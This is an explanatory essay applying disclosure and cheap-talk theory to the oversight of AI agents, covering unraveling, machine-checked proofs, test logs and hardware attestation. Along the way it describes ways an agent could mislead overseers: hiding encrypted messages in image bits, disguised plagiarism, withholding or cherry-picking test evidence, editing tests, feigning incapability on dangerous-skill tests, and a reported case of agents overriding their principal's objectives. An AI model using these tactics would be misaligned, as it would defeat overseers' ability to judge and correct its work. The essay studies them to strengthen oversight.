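# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and cheap talk in the oversight of AI agents

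## The overseer who knows less than the agent

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They write and run code, manage inboxes and place trades, often for hours at a stretch. The overseer, the person or system that judges the result, has usually seen much less of the work than the agent has. Much of what the overseer believes about the work comes from the agent's own report. Economists have studied such reports since the early 1980s, mostly those made by sellers who know their goods better than buyers do and by advisers who know more than the people they advise.

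How much an overseer can learn from an agent's claim depends largely on whether anyone can check it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when a seller can prove what it says, buyers can make it disclose the truth by treating silence as bad news. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender who can prove nothing and showed that a conflict of interest limits how much any message conveys. Both results depend on conditions that an AI agent and its overseer may not meet.

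### The informed oversight problem

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login code. While inspecting the codebase, it finds a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations run in an unlucky order. The rewrite will expose the bug and cause logins to fail when traffic is heavy. The executive cannot assess the code, so she will learn of the bug from the failure rate and complaints unless the agent tells her first.

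In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend), described the general form of this difficulty, called the informed oversight problem. It arises in training by approval, where an overseer scores each output and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is reliable only if the overseer knows whatever the agent knows about how good the output is.

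*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the condition for an overseer B and an agent A. The agent produces an output y whose true value to the overseer is U(y), and its reward is B(y), the overseer's estimate of that value. If the agent, using all it knows, cannot foresee any error in the estimate, then maximizing B(y) amounts to maximizing U(y). If it can foresee an error, the reward favors outputs that look better than they are.

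A more intelligent overseer still has this problem, because the agent may have thought of something while producing y that the overseer never did. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that should write original novels but instead copies one, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader far more intelligent than the system may not detect the copying, though anyone who compared the two books would see it at once. In the paper's other example, a system that draws cat pictures hides a message in the lowest-order bits of the image, encrypted so that only a third party can read it. Those bits look random, as they would without a message, so greater intelligence doesn't help an inspector detect it.

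jessicat adds a Sudoku case: the agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over a fragment, and the overseer, who can find solutions too, mostly finds ones that do not fit the fragment. A comment beneath a copy of *Informed oversight* points out that these cases differ in what the agent could show if asked. With the Sudoku it can produce the full solution. With the cat picture no short proof of innocence exists, only a proof of guilt, and the overseer's task is to get the agent to hand over evidence against its own work.

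Google DeepMind adopted the same principle in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). To rule out misalignment, the overseer should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced the output, and should endorse such outputs correctly. The principle does not cover harm the AI did not foresee. One way to meet this standard is to read the agent's reasoning directly, which requires some understanding of how the agent works inside. The overseer can also ask the agent to list a plan's main side effects, and the agent then either answers honestly or hides something. Christiano had suggested having the agent produce a report with each action and rewarding it for how informative the report is.

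### Senders, receivers and a piece of code

Once the overseer asks, the overseer and the agent are playing what economists call a sender-receiver game. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives the standard version. Chance determines the state of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and makes a decision. Each side's payoff depends on the state and the decision, and in some versions the sender's also depends on the message.

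A coding agent has finished a piece of work. The state is the quality of that work, q, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent knows q and the overseer does not. After the agent reports, the overseer grants a level of approval, a, which might represent a reward in training or how readily the change goes into the product. The overseer wants approval to match quality and loses (a − q)² when it does not. The agent always wants more approval. "Wants" here means only that the agent chooses whichever report brings the higher a, and implies nothing about an inner life.

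The overseer's best reply is easy to work out. Given a message m, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(a − q)² | m] = (a − E[q | m])² + Var(q | m)

The overseer controls only the first part and removes it by setting approval equal to the expected quality, a = E[q | m]. The second part, the variance, is the loss due to what the overseer still does not know. With no information, approval is 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/12. If the overseer learns only which half of the range q falls in, approval is 1/4 or 3/4 and the expected loss drops to 1/48. If the overseer learns q exactly, the loss is zero.

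Average approval is 1/2 in all three cases. So long as the overseer's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, an agent that doesn't yet know how its work has turned out can expect no gain from keeping the overseer ignorant. The conflict begins once the agent has seen q. If the quality is 0.2, the agent gets 0.2 from an informed overseer and 0.5 from an ignorant one, so it prefers the ignorant one. If the quality is 0.9, it prefers an informed overseer. Economists measure such conflicts by the sender's bias, b, which is the distance between the decision the sender wants and the one that is best for the receiver. This agent always wants approval of 1, so its bias is 1 − q and is largest when the work is worst. In other models b is a fixed amount, and the sender wants a decision slightly higher than the one that is best for the receiver.

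The game leaves out one part of Christiano's problem, which is that the agent may also act in ways the overseer does not see, such as cutting a corner. Sobel's general model includes a hidden action of this kind, but the two classic games drop it to study the message alone. Here, too, the work is already done and q is fixed. But an overseer who cannot tell 0.3 from 0.9 grants both the same approval, so the agent gains nothing by working to raise q from 0.3 to 0.9. What the overseer can learn from the agent's report therefore affects how good the work will be in the first place.

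An equilibrium of the game consists of a rule for the message the agent sends at each q, a rule for the approval the overseer gives after each message, and the overseer's beliefs about q after each message. Neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose that the agent can prove q, and that the overseer expects it to do so only when q is at least 0.6. Silence then means that q is below 0.6, and the overseer responds with approval of 0.3. These beliefs are consistent with the agent's expected behavior, but that behavior is not an equilibrium, because an agent with work of quality 0.5 could raise its approval from 0.3 to 0.5 by proving it.

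If the agent never sends a particular message at any q, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the overseer would believe on receiving it, and the theory leaves that belief largely open. The belief still matters because it determines what the agent would get by sending the message.

### Hard evidence and cheap talk

The agent in the example above could prove its claim, but agents often cannot, and this changes the game. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) traces the difference to the messages available to the sender. With cheap talk, the same messages are available in every state, so an agent with terrible code can say anything that an agent with excellent code can say. With hard evidence, the available messages depend on the state. For example, only an agent whose code passes every test can present a test run in which every test passes. The agent can withhold hard evidence but cannot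 fake it, because a false version would fail the overseer's check. Cheap talk is free to send, commits no one to anything, and cannot be checked by the overseer.

The same statement can be hard evidence or cheap talk, depending on who receives it. "All the tests pass" is hard evidence for an overseer who will run the tests again, but cheap talk for a chief executive who cannot.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) include hard evidence of ability in a general model of AI agents. An agent that can solve a hard problem can also fail it on purpose, but an agent that cannot solve it cannot pass. Only the more capable agent can therefore imitate the other. They express this as an ordering, in which one type of agent is above another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can.

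Sobel distinguishes withholding from lying by the accepted meaning of the words. Suppose quality, q, is 0.4. "Quality is 0.4" is the whole truth. "Quality is between 0.3 and 0.9" is true but withholds information, and silence is the extreme case, equivalent to saying that q is between 0 and 1. "Quality is above 0.6" is a lie. In his version of a disclosure game, any lie carries a prohibitive penalty, but the sender can choose any true statement, however vague. In a cheap-talk game, a lie carries no greater penalty than the truth.

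For Sobel, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than another available message would have. An agent can therefore deceive without lying, for example by keeping quiet when it could prove its work is worth 0.2 and leaving the overseer believing 0.5. It can also lie without deceiving. Suppose an agent and an overseer have identical interests and both understand that reports use an inverted scale, so that work of quality 0.9 is reported as 0.1. Nearly every report is then a lie by its accepted meaning, but the overseer learns q perfectly.

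People seem to distinguish withholding from lying. *Deceptive Communication*, a working paper on sender-receiver games, reports an experiment in which senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when the evasion was a partial truth. An AI agent may or may not share this preference, but an overseer who has ruled out lies can still be badly wrong.

### How well the models fit AI agents

Once it is clear who can prove what and who wants what, economic models let an overseer calculate the quality below which an agent stays silent, how much approval that silence deserves, and how much information, if any, a vague claim such as "the code is in good shape" carries. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the disclosure result to AI but cautions that the companies that design AI systems can raise usage through flattery and cues of trustworthiness, without making outputs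 that users can easily verify. In that case the aims belong to the company as much as to its software, so the model's "sender" may represent several parties.

The precision comes at the price of two assumptions. The sender must have reasonably stable aims, and the receiver must reason about them.

Economists call such situations principal-agent problems, in which a principal delegates to an agent whose knowledge or conduct the principal cannot fully see. People have disputed for years how far the literature on these problems applies to AI. The economist Robin Hanson began one well-known exchange with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's scenario in which AI systems gradually gain influence until humans lose control. Hanson objected that the literature on agency "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". According to him, the known problems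 arise when the agent's information and actions are hard to see, when outcomes are noisy, and when agents are unique or can easily coordinate. He argued that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off for having abler advisers, and that anyone who thinks AI is different bears the burden of argument.

The missing finding proves less than it seems to because, as Hanson himself notes, these models typically assume perfectly rational agents and so cannot show the effect of differences in intelligence. Most also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that someone will enforce the contract, which are the points at issue for advanced AI. Critics answered the monarch example with real child kings whose guardians deposed them, including Edward V of England. These objections do little to weaken the narrower use of the theory, though. Hidden information comes first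 on Hanson's list of aggravating factors, and an overseer reading an agent's report faces that problem whatever they believe about catastrophe.

Other writers largely assume the fit. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI systems. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with reading a reward function as an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every contingency and so leaves gaps the agent can exploit.

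A more basic worry is whether an AI system has aims at all. Bergemann and colleagues read the phrase "AI preferences" in three ways. On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the metaphorical reading, they are a compact description of consistent choices, with no claim about what happens inside the system. On the normative reading, they are a benchmark that strong systems should approach under competition, since an agent with incoherent preferences can be exploited. The metaphorical reading assumes the least, and it is enough for a sender-receiver game. There is also some evidence for it. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Mazeika and others (2025) in which models' pairwise choices became more consistent as the models grew larger. They concede that measured preferences can change with the prompt, so "stable" has to mean stable under given instructions.

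*Math for AI safety* (2026) defends attributing goals to AI agents on similar grounds. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Its example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site. They got that goal from another AI agent rather than a human.

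The theoretical models need an agent that responds to incentives, and having a goal does not guarantee that it will. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this response as measurable by how much an agent's behavior shifts when the terms of its contract change. Early evidence was mixed. A comment beneath Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior to differences in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. A sender like GPT-4 has stable dispositions but does not play the game as the theory predicts. *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that language-model agents typically exist for one task and then disappear, which leaves no agent to punish afterwards. This weakens models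 that rely on a sender's reputation more than it weakens models of a single exchange of report and approval.

The overseer, who is the receiver in a disclosure model, may be the weaker party. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents at work on code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and at times they misread evidence they had generated themselves. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at catching defects varied a good deal. The receiver in a disclosure model looks at a report and asks what the agent could have shown and did not. An overseer who doesn't notice that evidence is missing infers nothing from its absence, so an agent with poor work loses nothing by leaving it out.

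## Why skepticism can force full disclosure

An overseer who notices that evidence is missing and considers why can learn a great deal from an agent that would rather keep quiet. Under the right conditions, the overseer learns everything relevant to the decision it has to make. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) states the classic result that "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation." Economists call this unraveling, and they developed the idea by studying job markets, takeover bids and boxes of apples.

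### From lemons to disclosure laws

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, described what happens when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. Every car sells at one price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average falls. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered sellers of above-average goods who could instead have the quality certified and stay in the market. Using examples from labor markets, he found that certification "unravels from the top down". Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the later research, credit him with the first use of the term.

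Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, brought the question to securities law, which can require a bidder for a company's shares to state the purpose of the bid. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, then generalized their result. He distinguished a law against lying from a law that requires sellers to disclose information, and asked what the second adds if the first is already in force and proof costs nothing.

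When many sellers compete, a good seller whom buyers lump together with bad ones will prove its quality and charge more. Grossman took a harder case, a single seller whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. Such a seller has the most to gain from misleading its customers, but it still cannot do so if they reason well. An overseer reading one agent's report on one finished task is in much the same position as those customers.

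### Milgrom's salesman

In the same year, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turned the argument into what he called a persuasion game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Formally, the salesman asserts that the truth lies in a set S, and he may choose any S that contains the truth. If the data consist of a single score and that score is 4, he may report "4", "3 or 4" or "at least 2", but not "5". He may also report the set of all possible scores, which reveals nothing.

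The buyer then decides how many units to buy. If n units of quality q cost p each, the buyer's payoff is qF(n) − pn, where F rises with n but by less and less. Since the buyer does not know q, they rely on the quality they expect given the report, and they buy until one more unit is worth exactly its price:

E[q | S] · F′(n) = p

A buyer who expects higher quality therefore buys more. For example, if F(n) = 2√n and the price is 1, the buyer takes 9 units when expecting quality 3 and 25 units when expecting quality 5. The salesman earns a commission that grows with n, so he wants the buyer to think the quality is as high as possible, whatever it really is. The game between the coding agent and its overseer is the same, except that the overseer chooses a level of approval, a = E[q | S], instead of a purchase.

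Milgrom had to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and always buys the same amount. The salesman then has no reason to report anything informative, and because he never does, the buyer loses nothing by not listening. Neither can gain by changing course alone. But this holds only if the buyer would ignore even complete proof that the product is excellent, and a buyer who saw such proof would not want to ignore it. Milgrom therefore required the buyer to respond sensibly to every report the salesman could make, including reports he never makes in equilibrium. If the buyer unexpectedly sees proof that the quality is 5, he has to believe it, whereas unexpected cheap talk would leave him free to believe almost anything. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* includes the same restriction in its definition of equilibrium.

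### Unraveling in five steps or fewer

Suppose a coding agent's work has quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The agent knows the quality and can prove it without giving anything up. The overseer's approval equals the quality it expects.

If the overseer expects every agent to stay silent, silence carries no information, and the overseer responds with the average quality, which is 3. An agent with work of quality 4 or 5 can do better by proving it. The overseer can foresee this, so it should expect silence only from agents with work of quality 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2. The agent with quality 3 had nothing to gain from disclosing when the response to silence was 3, but now it does. The table shows this reasoning through to its end. Its last column gives the overseer's expected loss, the average of (a − q)² over all five qualities.

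| Qualities expected to stay silent | Approval for silence | Qualities that gain by disclosing | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The overseer goes through these steps by reasoning alone, and an overseer who foresees the result can start at the last row. No earlier row can be an equilibrium, because in each one some agent would rather disclose. In the last row, an agent with work of quality 1 gets the same approval whether it proves this or says nothing.

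If quality can be any number between 0 and 1, the chain has no last step, but the approval for silence still falls toward zero. In the earlier example, silence earned approval of 0.3. Agents with quality above 0.3 will therefore disclose, which lowers the approval for silence to 0.15. Agents with quality above 0.15 then disclose too, and so on.

An agent may try to be vague instead of silent. Grossman gives the example of a seller whose closed boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. If a label reads "at least six", a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer can conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. An agent with work of quality 3 therefore reveals just as much by proving "at least 3" as by proving "exactly 3".

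### Proof that no agent can hide

Full disclosure is an equilibrium when the overseer assumes each agent has the lowest quality consistent with its report. An agent with quality q can only make reports that include q, so the lowest quality consistent with any of them is at most q. The agent therefore cannot get approval above q. It gets q by proving its quality exactly, so it cannot gain by being vague.

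A second argument rules out equilibria in which some agents hide their quality by being vague. Suppose that agents of different qualities all make the same report. They all receive the same approval, equal to their average quality. The best of them is above that average and could receive more by proving its quality, so it would leave the group. The same reasoning applies to the agents that remain, so no equilibrium can have agents of different qualities making the same report. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, regard this as the more powerful of the two arguments because it covers every equilibrium.

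Milgrom's own proof is shorter and also handles a continuous range of qualities. Write a(q) for the approval that an agent of quality q ends up with. Two facts hold in any equilibrium:

a(q) ≥ q for every q

E[a(q)] = E[q]

The inequality holds because each agent could have proved its quality. The equality holds because an overseer whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule is right on average. If approval never falls below quality and the two have the same average, they must be equal, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. If one agent got more approval than its work deserved, another would have to get less, and that agent would have disclosed its quality.

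The proof guarantees somewhat less than the phrase "full disclosure" suggests. Milgrom means that the salesman conceals nothing that would change the purchase, which depends only on expected quality. Suppose an overseer adds a score for security to a score for readability and bases its approval on the total. It will learn the total, but it may not learn that the code is very clear and has a serious security hole, because an agent whose code is mediocre in both respects could have the same total and make the same report. To learn about the hole, the overseer has to make its approval depend on the hole itself and not just on the total.

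### Favorable news and the direction of interest

In the five-quality example, the agent could prove quality itself. Most real evidence, such as a test result, only makes some qualities more likely than others. Milgrom's paper is largely about when one piece of evidence is better news than another. He calls observation x "more favorable" than observation y if x leaves people more optimistic than y does, whatever they believed beforehand, unless they were already certain. More optimistic means that the chance they assign to quality exceeding any given level is at least as high after x as after y, and higher for some levels.

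He proved that this is the same as a condition on likelihoods. Let f(x | q) be the probability of observing x when quality is q. Then x is more favorable than y exactly when, for every pair of qualities with q′ above q,

f(x | q′) / f(x | q) > f(y | q′) / f(y | q)

Suppose sound code passes a certain test suite 90 percent of the time and flawed code passes 30 percent of the time. Sound code is then 3 times as likely as flawed code to pass and 1/7 as likely to fail, so a pass is more favorable. An overseer who initially thought the code equally likely to be sound or flawed will think it 75 percent likely to be sound after a pass and 12.5 percent after a failure. An overseer who started at 10 percent will move to 25 percent after a pass and to less than 2 percent after a failure. Both consider a pass better news than a failure, even though they disagree about how likely the code is to be sound.

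Not all evidence can be ranked this way. A very short patch may come from an agent that found the exact line at fault or from one that gave up. If excellent and terrible work both produce short patches more often than middling work does, whether a short patch is good news depends on what the overseer already believed. An overseer who thought the work was either middling or excellent should be encouraged, while one who thought it was either middling or terrible should be worried.

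Milgrom used the ranking in a second version of his game, where the buyer can take in only some of the data. Suppose the agent has twenty test scores and the overseer has time to look at three. If higher scores are more favorable and all the scores come from the same kind of test, there is an equilibrium in which the agent shows its three best. If those are 98, 95 and 91, the overseer assumes that none of the other seventeen is higher than 91, the lowest score shown. Some information stays hidden, but the agent gets no undeserved credit for the scores it left out.

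This argument assumes that every agent wants more approval, whatever the quality of its work, so the overseer can infer what a silent agent is hiding. If some agents want to look better than they are and others want to look worse, perhaps because good results bring harder assignments, silence could conceal either good or bad work, and no single interpretation of silence would deter both kinds of agent. Ali and colleagues state the requirement more generally, that each possible report must have a "worst-case type", which no agent able to make that report would want to be mistaken for.

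Agents may instead want to seem incapable, for example on a test of dangerous skills. A skeptical overseer who knows this should treat missing evidence as a sign of high capability. That inference is sound, but it may not lead agents to prove they lack the skill, because an agent can fail the test and still have it.

The agent must also gain something from disclosure. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to her. If she does, the monopolist charges exactly that much and she gains nothing from the purchase, so she has no reason to distinguish herself from buyers who value it less. An overseer could create the same problem by raising the standard each time an agent proves its work is good, leaving the agent no better off.

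### Low approval in place of a duty to disclose

Grossman's answer about disclosure laws also applies to oversight. Where the conditions hold, the overseer needs a way to catch false evidence and must give low approval when evidence is missing, but it doesn't need a rule that obliges the agent to reveal what it knows.

The overseer would check the evidence for each claim and disregard any claim without it. Grossman likewise treats a claim that the seller won't guarantee as equivalent to saying nothing. The overseer would then assume the work is the worst that the remaining evidence allows, and base its approval on that assumption. Suppose an agent proposes to rewrite a company's login code and attaches a repeatable test showing that a single user can log in, but no evidence about heavy traffic. A skeptical overseer assumes that logins fail under load. If they don't, the agent can attach a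 load test, and has good reason to do so.

The overseer never had to mention heavy traffic in its instructions. This is an advantage over a list of required disclosures, because the person writing the list may not know what to include. But the overseer does have to think of heavy traffic when the report arrives, or at least have a low opinion of any work whose behavior has not been shown.

A duty to disclose can also backfire. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers who must reveal all their findings choose to find out less. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, and a coding agent under the same rule could run fewer tests. A skeptical receiver may still learn what the agent finds, though skepticism does not determine how much the agent investigates. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studied a sender who gathers information out of the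 receiver's sight and has only limited scope to misreport it. In equilibrium the receiver is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. If the sender is a coding agent, neither it nor the receiver learns of bugs it never looked for.

In the five-quality example, only agents with work of quality 1 stay silent, so approval of 1 is the correct estimate for a silent agent. The overseer would choose it anyway and doesn't have to force itself to carry out a threat. The overseer also doesn't need experience with the agent. Grossman stressed that his buyers learn nothing from past dealings and reason only from what the seller would gain by each statement. This reasoning suits language-model agents, which often have no track record.

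*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* defines verifiable disclosure as material an AI system produces that keeps the user's effort in checking to a minimum. The paper's suggested ways to obtain it include prompts that require evidence, loops in which other agents challenge the output, and records of where information came from. According to disclosure theory, asking for evidence works only if the agent also gets less for an answer without evidence than for one with it.

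### Who pays when a condition fails

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling in markets and call several of them strong. Some concern rivalry between sellers or differences between buyers and drop out when one agent reports to one overseer. Five conditions remain:

- Disclosure is free.
- The overseer knows that the agent has the relevant information.
- The agent can prove any true claim about its work.
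- The overseer knows in which direction the agent would like to mislead.
- The overseer notices what is missing and draws the inference.

If proof is costly, some agents may decide that disclosing isn't worth the cost. For example, an agent with work of quality 2 will not spend 0.6 to raise its approval from 1.5 to 2, so the overseer cannot tell that work from work of quality 1. Costs do not always prevent full disclosure, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes the belief that they do as common but incorrect. The overseer's own costs also matter. *Verification Required* (2026), which studies persuasion by language-model agents, notes that silence becomes suspicious when evidence is easy to provide and verify, but that in practice verification is costly and many attributes cannot be verified at all.

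When evidence is too coarse to prove every true claim, good agents can be undervalued. Grossman mentions a doctor whose patient would need four years of medical school to follow the proof of the doctor's skill. The doctor can easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify it. Similarly, an agent whose work is worth 4, but which can prove only that it is worth at least 2, may get approval of only 2 from a strict overseer.

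Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty, which requires only that a failure be visible afterwards. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to its buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A seller who promises to pay $6,000 if it breaks down leaves the buyer equally well off either way, so the buyer no longer needs to know how reliable the car is. Grossman showed that a buyer who dislikes risk should be suspicious of any lesser warranty, because the seller would prefer it only if it were more profitable than the full one, and the extra profit would come at the buyer's expense. An AI agent generally has no money to pledge, but the company that supplies it does.

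When an overseer does not notice omissions, the loss falls on the overseer. Suppose it gives 3 to every silent agent in the five-quality example. Agents with work of quality 4 and 5 still disclose and get 4 and 5. Those with work of quality 1 and 2 stay silent and get 3, and the overseer's expected loss is 1 instead of 0. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospitals may similarly not publish poor ratings because patients go on believing that their own hospital is above average. An overseer can also be misled if it is wrong about which way the agent wants to sway it, because it will take an omission as good news when it should take it as bad.

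The remaining condition is that the overseer knows that the agent is informed. Of all the conditions, this one hurts honest agents most when it fails. Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that the unraveling argument assumes every seller knows the quality of its own goods. Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed a lot here. In his game, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so a salesman with nothing more to report can prove it.

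An agent whose test environment crashed before it could run anything has no evidence to withhold and no idea how good its work is. The quality is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, so the right approval is 3. A strict overseer assumes that the agent is hiding something and gives it 1, which raises the overseer's own expected loss on such work from 2 to 6. If the overseer gives more for silence, agents that do have evidence of bad work will stay silent too. Their work lowers the average quality among silent agents, so the honest agent still gets less than 3. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) observes that, in the research on this problem, the trouble arises when a sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. A complete log of the session, kept where the agent could not edit it, would let this agent show that the tests never ran.

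## Which claims by an AI agent can be verified

A session log proves something only to an overseer who can read it and knows that the agent could not edit it. Other overseers have to rely on the agent's word. A claim is hard evidence for an overseer who has the resources to run a check that the claim would fail if it were false, and cheap talk for any other overseer.

Checking a claim may take money, time, skill or equipment. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the blog to look at the proof, which ran to 13 million lines. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, so they told Anthropic that they could make no claims about the proof until they had seen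 the code compile. Anthropic then gave them access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. The same proof became hard evidence for this mathematician only once they had the larger machine.

Most readers of such a proof will never run it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. An overseer may reasonably rely on someone else's check, provided that person would have reported a failure.

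### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof has passed an exhaustive check, usually by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. As this kind of evidence becomes easier to produce, an overseer has more reason to wonder why an agent did not supply it.

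In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. When code passes Lean's check, the formal statement in it is proved, but the reader still has to check whether that statement is the one the paper announces.

A Lean statement can easily differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Xena Project gives the example of a line of Lean that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement in Lean. But Lean would accept a proof of a statement that is true but weaker than the one intended. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code,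 about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code did more, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" cannot tell these cases from the rest.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

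The check also does not cover the agent's explanation of why the theorem is true. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiled although the original argument was wrong. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written lemma uses four extra derivatives to bound a function, while the closest Lean result uses five. They do not say that the written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But anyone who wants to reuse the lemma as written has to check it separately.

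### Test results and logs

Rerunning the tests can confirm an agent's claim that they all pass, but it doesn't show how the code behaves in situations that no test covers. If the agent wrote the tests or could edit them, a pass may be very weak evidence that the code works.

Some faults also appear only occasionally. Suppose the race condition in the login code makes a load test fail in one run out of five. An overseer who repeats the test once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it pass, but the chance of seeing it pass twenty times in a row is about 1 percent. The claim becomes more verifiable with each run the overseer can do.

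The agent can exploit the same randomness. If its code fails a test half the time and it runs the test five times, it has a 31 in 32 chance of at least one pass, and it can attach the record of that run. The record is genuine proof of the pass, but an extract from a log doesn't show what else happened, and here the overseer also needs to know about the failures.

A complete log would include the runs that an extract leaves out. In Milgrom's game, a buyer who saw a salesman's three best scores could allow for the selection because he knew how many scores there were. An overseer who has only an extract does not know how many runs the agent made. The overseer can rely on a log as complete only if a program outside the agent's control writes it and the overseer knows that the agent did not also work somewhere else. A complete log of a long session may be too long for a person to read, but a program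 can search it for every failed test.

### Hardware attestation

An overseer who doesn't control the computer may still find out which program wrote the log. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that isolates a running program from the rest of the machine. The hardware can issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof that the program inside is the expected one, unaltered. The attestation doesn't show that the program is well designed, and its reliability depends on the security of the hardware.

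Such evidence is useful only if the recipient responds to it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with language models as the recipients. Each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of an invention. The inventor's agent can safely answer in a secure environment that deletes everything if the two sides reach no deal. The researchers ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four scenarios five times, for 2,000 runs. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also judged how much of the invention each reply gave away, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attestations were simulated.

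| What the prompt stated | Attestation | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | None available | 0.303 |
| The environment is secure | None available | 0.445 |
| The environment is secure | Passed | 0.468 |
| The environment is secure | Failed | 0.091 |

The bare claim of security raised disclosure by almost half. A passed attestation added little on average, but seven models disclosed more than they had after the bare claim and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o fell from 0.750 to 0.219. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, to less than they disclosed when told that the environment was not secure.

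Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety. Their figures also allow a milder reading, because all ten models disclosed more after a passed attestation than after a failed one, and the prompts for the two were identical. The prompt with the bare claim differed from both because it did not tell the model to call a verification tool before replying. That instruction may explain part of the drop in the three models that disclosed less after a pass than after the bare claim.

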